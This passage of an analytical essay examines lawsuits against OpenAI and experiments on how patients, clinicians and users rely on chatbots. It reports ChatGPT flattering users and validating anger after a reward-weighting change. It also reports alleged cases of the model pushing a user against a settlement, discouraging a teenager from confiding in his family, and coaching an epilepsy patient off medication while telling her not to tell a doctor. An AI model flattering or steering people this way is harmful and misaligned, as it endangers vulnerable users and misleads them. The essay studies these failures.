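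Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million. In its complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon says ChatGPT helped a woman file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then a new lawsuit. Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing her to break a settlement and helping her abuse the courts.

If the allegations are true, telling users to consult a professional would not have helped, because Dela Torre had done so and received the right answer before the chatbot's reply turned her against it. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying failure was the product's design, not hallucination, because the product had no firm barrier between giving legal information and acting as a lawyer. The chatbot's reported readiness to side with an upset user also looks like sycophancy,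 which may be harder to remove than fake citations. In the analysis that UA.News describes, newer models approved of users' preferences more often than older ones.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports its argument that ChatGPT is "not a 'person'" but a tool that predicts words. The argument has some force against Nippon's claim, which relies on an Illinois law that bars unlicensed persons from practising law. Kalish thinks the obvious fit is a different Illinois law, from 1917, that bars corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. A ruling on OpenAI's argument could depend on the wording of an old licensing law and leave open whether a developer should be held responsible for bad legal advice.

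### *Walters v. OpenAI*

An earlier case, about defamation, did reach a decision. In 2023 a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce made-up information before and had read OpenAI's warnings. He established within an hour and a half that the claim was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

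Walters sued anyway, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the main reasoning. A statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as fact, and the court held that a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have taken ChatGPT's statement as fact without trying to verify it. The court also found no proof of negligence or of the more serious fault that a public figure must show, and Walters had admitted suffering no actual damage.

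Before the ruling, Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and then repeats the story. If disclaimers were enough, he argued in a brief quoted by Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), libel law would be very different. Goldman, who thought the lawsuit was terrible, said that if such warnings defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed.

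The ruling is narrower than that. Besides the warnings, Riehl had experience and a particular reason for doubt, since the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT and thought it was a search engine. A court that treated him as a reader in Riehl's position would assume that warnings work, which Skitka's experiment gives reason to doubt. The combination of *Mata* and *Walters* is also uncomfortable, because a court may tell a reader who believed the chatbot that no reasonable person would have, while a reader who doubted it has suffered no harm to sue over.

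Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make false statements. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. That objection is fair under a negligence rule but would have less force under the EU's product liability directive. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Someone harmed by an invented court case could offer such evidence, because looking up a citation before showing it to the user is an easy and well-defined precaution.

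## Experiments with patients and clinicians who consult AI

Court records contain only the false citations that somebody noticed. In an experiment, the researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they can measure how often people accept the wrong ones.

### How researchers measure reliance

Many of these experiments follow a pattern from older research on human advice. A "judge" answers a question, hears from an "advisor" and then gives a final answer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that compare the first answer with the final one. The switch fraction shows how often people who disagree with the advice change their answer to match it. Weight of advice is for numerical answers, and shows how far people move:

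weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the father first guesses 6 millilitres of fever medicine, the chatbot recommends 10, and he settles on 9. His weight of advice is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.75. He would score 0 if he ignored the chatbot and 1 if he adopted its answer. The right dose is 5 millilitres, so he moved further from it. He would also score 0.75 for moving three quarters of the way towards a correct dose, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the advice is right.

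To judge whether people relied on AI appropriately, researchers need to measure separately how often they follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. In an invented example, two nurses each decide whether 100 patients need a doctor urgently. In 60 cases, each nurse's first answer matches the software's, and both are correct. In the other 40, their answers differ, and the software is right 30 times and the nurse 10 times.

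| In the 40 disagreements | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the software is right (30 cases) | 18 | 23 |
| Switches when the software is wrong (10 cases) | 6 | 1 |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 60% |
| Rightly follows | 60% | 77% |
| Rightly rejects | 40% | 90% |
| Correct final answers | 22 | 32 |

The nurses have the same switch fraction, but the first follows the software equally often whether it is right or wrong. She gets more answers correct than she would have alone (10) but fewer than if she had always followed the software (30). The second nurse does better than the software because she can tell when to ignore it.

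The rates are harder to interpret if researchers don't record people's answers before they see the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided. Conversations are even harder to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a chatbot may argue for two options at once, and a user may accept its argument but not its recommendation. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing how well people do with the AI, how well they do without it, and how well the AI does alone.

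### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues made that comparison in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

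Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

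When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

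The fall from 95% to under 35% overstates how much good advice went to waste. The level of care matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, and the models alone chose the wrong level more than 40% of the time. Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better at this than the people who used it. The scoring for conditions also accepted any match in a list, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. This may have inflated the models' scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the control group, which Bean and colleagues scored by the same rule, did better than the chatbot users.

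### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show two losses, one on the way into the model and one on the way out.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Information was first lost when the model got the case from a participant instead of from the doctors' text. Bean and colleagues examined 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. It is hard to call this the patient's mistake, because people often don't know which symptoms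 matter, and finding out is part of a doctor's job.

The models also made errors. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number. In two transcripts, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more detail.

Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o sent one of them to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model. But only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed. The omission may explain part of the difference, but it doesn't excuse the second reply, since GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

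The second loss was larger. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but at most half that share of participants' final answers did. Command R+ users named the fewest relevant conditions, even though that model's replies included them most often. The models' replies contained an average of 2.21 suggested conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than someone picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

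Much of this is underreliance. A participant who reads the right condition in the chat but leaves it out of their answer has relied too little on the model, while one who follows its advice to lie down in a dark room has relied on it too much. Participants gave no answer before the conversation, so the trial can't provide a switch fraction or show how often each mistake occurred. It does show that they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, which can lead to either mistake.

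### The tests that missed the problem

A developer who had run the usual tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. The exam scores had little relation to how well people did.

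Simulated patients can hold a conversation with a model, but their results predicted human choices about care only weakly and did not predict at all which conditions people would name. In 300 trial runs, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted one of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, well above the rates for human participants. They were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

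Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues argue more broadly that exam-style tests can't measure clinical ability because real cases require more nuanced decisions, Science News reports in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* Bean and colleagues add evidence that even a test with realistic cases can mislead if no real person takes part.

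Their trial was artificial too. The participants weren't ill, earned £2.25 each and worked from a written description. A person in pain can feel where it hurts and has a stronger reason to explain it well, but may also be frightened and in a hurry, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical exams but left open whether their users would too. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking more questions, but the second depends on how people interpret the answer.

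### What readers can't tell from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial explanation for the second loss. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The probability of the option it chooses is a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Across their experiments, Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

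One of their measures compares the confidence given to a randomly chosen right answer with the confidence given to a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their reliability that hardly reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

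The second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. If confidence leads people to act, a developer could raise the acceptance rate by making answers longer without changing the facts in them.

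Two features of the study limit how far its results apply. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the models would answer correctly only about 50% to 63% of the time. A reader who trusts almost every answer would look badly overconfident on these questions, but nearly accurate with a model that is right 95% of the time. Most of the readers were also not experts in the subjects. After seeing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, they chose the same option 82% of the time.

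### Radiologists and nurses

Doctors and nurses know more than patients and have a professional duty to check, so they should be better at catching a machine's mistakes. The best-known experiment suggests that they are, but not by enough.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had prepared but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the study's design and results.

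| Readers | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to answer correctly, though they still got most of those cases wrong. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which resembles a new tool doing well in its first week on a ward. But an error rate of 30% is high, and radiologists who learned the right answers afterwards would probably stop trusting such a tool. The figures show how far radiologists will follow a suggestion they think comes from AI, but they don't measure how often a working product would mislead them.

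A smaller study had each reader examine the same scans with and without AI, which gives a better idea of what they would have decided alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging spots in brain arteries on 20 scans. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Experience seems to have fully protected the most experienced readers, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

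*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the set-up. Each participant monitored ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

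Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Better performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others. Suppose a nurse without AI rates her concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for the others. If the score is the gap between the two, a fall of 100% reduces it to zero, and a larger fall means she is more concerned about the patients who are not emergencies.

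If both figures use unaided nurses as the baseline, the AI would still help on average as long as less than about a third of its predictions were badly misleading. That is little reassurance in a hospital, because a ward could adopt the system because of its average benefit and its nurses could still overlook the patients whose condition the AI misjudged most.

The notes on the data made very little difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". This casts some doubt on the FDA's test of decision-support software, which is based on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. The participants could see the contrary data and still mostly followed the prediction, much as Skitka's students did with their aid. However, nearly all the Ohio State participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how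 much experience would have helped.

### The model, the interface or the task

In Bean and colleagues' trial, models that could name the right condition 95% of the time left their users no better off than people with a search engine. That result doesn't have to mean the models failed. The interface may be at fault, since a medical product could have users describe where the pain is, when it started and how bad it is before it suggests anything. The task may also be at fault, since patients don't need to list conditions to get good care, and the chatbots did not measurably worsen the choice that would have affected their care.

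The point about the task is partly valid. The trial is stronger evidence that chatbots didn't help than that they made people worse off, because the control group did better only at naming conditions.

The point about the interface is probably right as well, but it does little to excuse the developer. A red bar that draws attention away from everything around it is a design fault, and the company that built the system is responsible for it. The line between model and interface is also blurred in a chatbot. A developer can train the model to ask a worried person whether the headache came on suddenly, a deployer can instruct it to ask, or a designer can build the question into a form. An exam score for the model alone would not have revealed that nobody had done this, whichever of them should have.

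### Remedies that researchers have tested

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a model's wording could convey its confidence to readers. They had models write explanations beginning with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then kept only readers' ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's own probability. In those cases, readers' confidence came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from data they had already collected, so no reader used a chatbot whose wording always matched its probability.

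The matched wording didn't help people answer the questions correctly. Readers could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. The wording may be more useful than this result suggests, because readers had to choose an answer on the spot. The father can check the dose printed on the bottle or ring a pharmacist in the morning. An "I'm not sure" from the chatbot would help him a good deal if it made him look at the label.

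Other remedies have drawbacks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* and find that explanations can backfire and that statements of uncertainty are often less useful because the model's confidence is unreliable. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them decide first, adds effort and can lead them to reject good advice.

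Liu and colleagues looked for a way to intervene only when someone seems to be relying too much on a chatbot. They gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors and asked them to take a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. People who left more of the errors in their final work tended to skip the instructions, paste whole sections and return repeatedly to the chatbot's answers. Some of them hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the error anyway. People who caught more errors read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

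A product could use the signs Liu and colleagues identified to time a warning, but they have not yet tested one. Their participants also had a reason to rely on the chatbot, since the researchers told them to complete the tasks with it and to take the experiment seriously, or risk losing part of their pay.

Morey and colleagues instead propose what their laboratory calls joint activity testing, in which researchers evaluate the people and the AI together on cases where the AI does well, cases where it is mediocre and cases where it is badly wrong. The last group is essential because a trial with a good system and ordinary patients may contain too few serious errors to show how nurses respond to them. The method can't make people better at catching errors, but a hospital can use it before buying the system to find out whether people miss them.

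Bean and colleagues likewise recommend that developers test with human users before releasing a system for health care. Cost is the usual objection to such testing. Their payments to participants came to only about £2,900, although doctors also had to write the scenarios and researchers had to run and analyse the trial. Once the scenarios exist, a developer could give them to a few hundred new people each time it changes the model.

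## GPT-4o, flattery and the lawsuits over "misuse"

Testing a system on users can mislead a developer if the test mainly records what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company released it to everyone but withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

### The April 2025 update

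OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the GPT-4o update it released over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version.

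OpenAI updates ChatGPT by training an existing model further. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

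Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The frank reply has the higher total if clicks make up less than 37.5% of the weighting, and the flattering reply does if they make up more. A company could pass that threshold without anyone deciding to reward flattery, especially if several teams each changed the weights a little.

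OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels, before anyone knows how it turns out, so the father with the fever medicine might well have given one.

None of the checks before release stopped the update. The automated tests and the trial with users generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, and it did not include the work OpenAI's researchers were doing on emotional reliance.

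The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. A model that misled well-meaning people was therefore less likely to be blocked than one that helped malicious users. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users approved of the model, despite testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

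OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and more user control over ChatGPT's personality. Giving users more control seems a weak remedy for sycophancy, because the people most at risk may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI's account of what went wrong has no figures on how strongly users preferred the flattering version or how much each change to the model contributed to the flattery, so outsiders can't check its explanation.

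### Experiments on flattery and warmth

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues studied how flattering models affect their users. They compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

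Participants who received sycophantic replies were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, which would explain why OpenAI's user trial looked so good. The experiments measured only what people intended to do, though, so participants who felt less like apologising may still have apologised later.

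In the study that Bengio and colleagues summarised, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models tuned to sound warm made more errors. They trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers, such as medical and factual ones. The warm versions were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training models to sound colder did not generally have the same effect, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the errors.

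The study, which *Nature* published in 2026, doesn't show that a warm model has to be less accurate. A developer might avoid much of the loss of accuracy by rewarding warmth and accuracy together. The study also measured only the models' answers, so nobody knows how many of the extra errors people would have believed.

### Testing for emotional reliance

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) announced that OpenAI would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, obligations or well-being. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment. At the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported in the spring, that would be 750,000 people.

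OpenAI's new test counts a reply against the model if it encourages a user to neglect friends for a chatbot, even though the neglect can look like the user's personal problem. According to OpenAI, another language model grades whether replies break the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI reported that the score rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version. The test uses difficult conversations chosen to provoke bad replies, so the 0.507 doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies were bad.

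Clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the October version gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The two results are compatible because the clinicians used a different model for comparison. But across the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that a score of 0.976 is more precise than the standard it is based on.

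Part of the difficulty is deciding how much reliance is too much. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the threshold is fairly clear for factual answers, where overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong. Emotional support has no equivalent threshold. They count reliance on it as excessive when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. They then examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

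At least one behaviour linked to emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm to the user or their relationships appeared in only 10.5%. A test that treated every such behaviour as harmful would therefore raise many false alarms. The rates may be quite different for ChatGPT, which many people use mainly for work or homework.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that tests of single replies miss harm that builds up over time. For example, a lonely person may be harmed by 200 sympathetic messages that each make it easier to avoid other people, even if any one of them would be fine. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in August 2025, when a spokesperson said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, "where parts of the model's safety training may degrade", as quoted in Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's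 suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025).

OpenAI has since tested longer conversations. It later tested safeguards across several conversations and reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases for GPT-5.5 Instant. These tests still score what the model writes. To learn whether people become less dependent, researchers would have to follow the users, much as Bean and colleagues had to look at participants' answers as well as the chatbot's.

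### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update it later withdrew. That update can't have contributed to his death, and his parents' complaint concerns GPT-4o as it was before the update.

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the complaint, which says that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it within months. His parents allege that it fostered psychological dependence, discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts, and gave him instructions and encouragement. They accuse OpenAI of defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence.

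They also allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. If these figures are right, OpenAI had the data but did little with it, as Tesla did with its log of McGee's strikeouts.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In the filing, quoted by Futurism, it blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", to the extent that anything could count as a cause. Defence lawyers often list every available argument at this stage to avoid losing any, which may explain the long list. But "misuse" here covers the conduct of a teenager in distress who was not trying to harm anyone else.

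OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth", according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also said Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and said in December that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

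The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, The Decoder reports.

In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to combine the case with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI had supported the petition, and the Raines had opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put all 12 cases on hold until a judge could take over the joint proceeding. The order covers how the courts will manage the cases and does not address whether Adam misused ChatGPT. In October, plaintiffs' lawyers were still filing suits that they expected to be added to the proceeding.

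### The suit over Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in Seattle in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October. According to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026), The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT.

Amazon had told Wan in November 2025 that it would lay her off. She worried that lamotrigine, her epilepsy medicine, was slowing her thinking and speech, and in January she asked ChatGPT about reducing her daily dose from 400 to 300 milligrams. ChatGPT called the reduction reasonable and "entirely achievable", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*. Her parents allege that GPT-4o then drew up a schedule to stop the medicine completely in about 25 days and told her not to mention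 it to a doctor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Her neurologist told the Times that he would not have considered even a reduction for a patient like her.

Wan raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional, but in many chats it didn't. When she wrote that she felt a little scared, it told her she had "absolutely no need to worry". It described her confusion and a lapse in memory as signs that her brain was adjusting. She took her doubts back to the source of the problem, as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether the case it had invented was real.

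OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. He said newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention and at asking for missing information, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February, about a day after Wan died. Improving later models may protect other people, but it doesn't refute the claim that the one Wan used was defective. OpenAI had not responded in court when the suit became public, so it was unclear whether it would plead misuse again.

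No court has tested the allegations, and the medical findings do not settle what caused Wan's death. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis doctors use when they find no other explanation. A test after her death found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level, which fits the claim that she had stopped taking it. Stopping epilepsy medicine can bring seizures back and make such a death more likely. But such deaths also happen to people who take their medicine, and a low drug level can't show that Wan would have lived had she kept taking it.

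Wan's parents also have to connect the chatbot to her decision. She already wanted a lower dose and had a reason for it, so OpenAI could argue that she might have reduced it anyway. Their best reply is that she first asked about reducing it by a quarter, while the alleged schedule took her to zero.

The parents also argue that OpenAI could have prevented the advice. The company's public rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, while its guidance against giving regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to make a firm rule and should have made one for prescription medicines. This gives the court an alternative design to consider, which Walters didn't offer in his defamation case. A complete ban on advice about prescription medicines could also do harm if it kept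 ChatGPT from telling someone that stopping a medicine suddenly is dangerous. A narrower rule against writing a plan to stop a medicine without the prescribing doctor would avoid most of that problem.

### What a misuse defence has to show

In California, misuse is a complete defense for a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a user's fault may reduce the damages, as McGee's did in Florida, without ending the case.

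OpenAI will have trouble showing that it could not foresee what Adam Raine did. Its terms forbade users to seek advice about self-harm, which suggests it expected that some would. In October 2025, it described its safety measures for suicide and self-harm as "longstanding". The company could reply that it foresaw dangerous questions but not months of conversation with someone who kept getting round its safeguards. It did write in May 2025 that, a year earlier, it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This argument would be stronger if the transcripts show that Adam knowingly evaded refusals, although manufacturers can often predict deliberate evasion too.

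The argument would be even weaker in Wan's case. By January 2026 OpenAI had publicly described both the flattery and the emotional reliance, and that month it launched ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions.

The warnings in the terms of use are also weak evidence, because people agree to them once and rarely think of them again. Skitka's students had a more direct warning and still followed the machine. OpenAI's better argument is that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help at least 100 times, during the conversations that mattered. Those messages count for less if ChatGPT recommended a crisis line and then carried on as before, because the two responses conflicted. Finding out how often that happened requires reading the transcripts, not just counting the referrals.

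Courts also consider more than warnings. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, says that courts have begun to examine particular software features as they examine parts of other products, looking at defaults, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. In Raine, they might ask why hundreds of flagged messages did not lead ChatGPT to end the conversation or bring in a person. Alerting a parent might make some teenagers stop talking to anyone, but a court could still ask whether OpenAI had considered it.

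ChatGPT's responses also complicate OpenAI's defence. According to the two families, ChatGPT encouraged the conduct that OpenAI may now want to call misuse, and in Wan's case it praised her for no longer relying on a doctor's prescription. If a jury accepts that, it will probably struggle to see the user's behaviour as a departure from how the product worked. OpenAI's statement that safety training can degrade in long interactions would help the families, though it doesn't prove that this happened in Adam's or Wan's conversations.

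Based on what is public so far, OpenAI's strongest defense in both cases appears to be causation, and its weakest that the harm was unforeseeable. Adam had been at risk for years, according to the company, and Wan had a disease that can kill without warning. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't be responsible for every user's death just because that person had been talking to its chatbot. But OpenAI can argue that its product didn't cause the harm without claiming that anyone misused it.

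Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also argue that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to make users dependent. California's attorney general sued in November, also over deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

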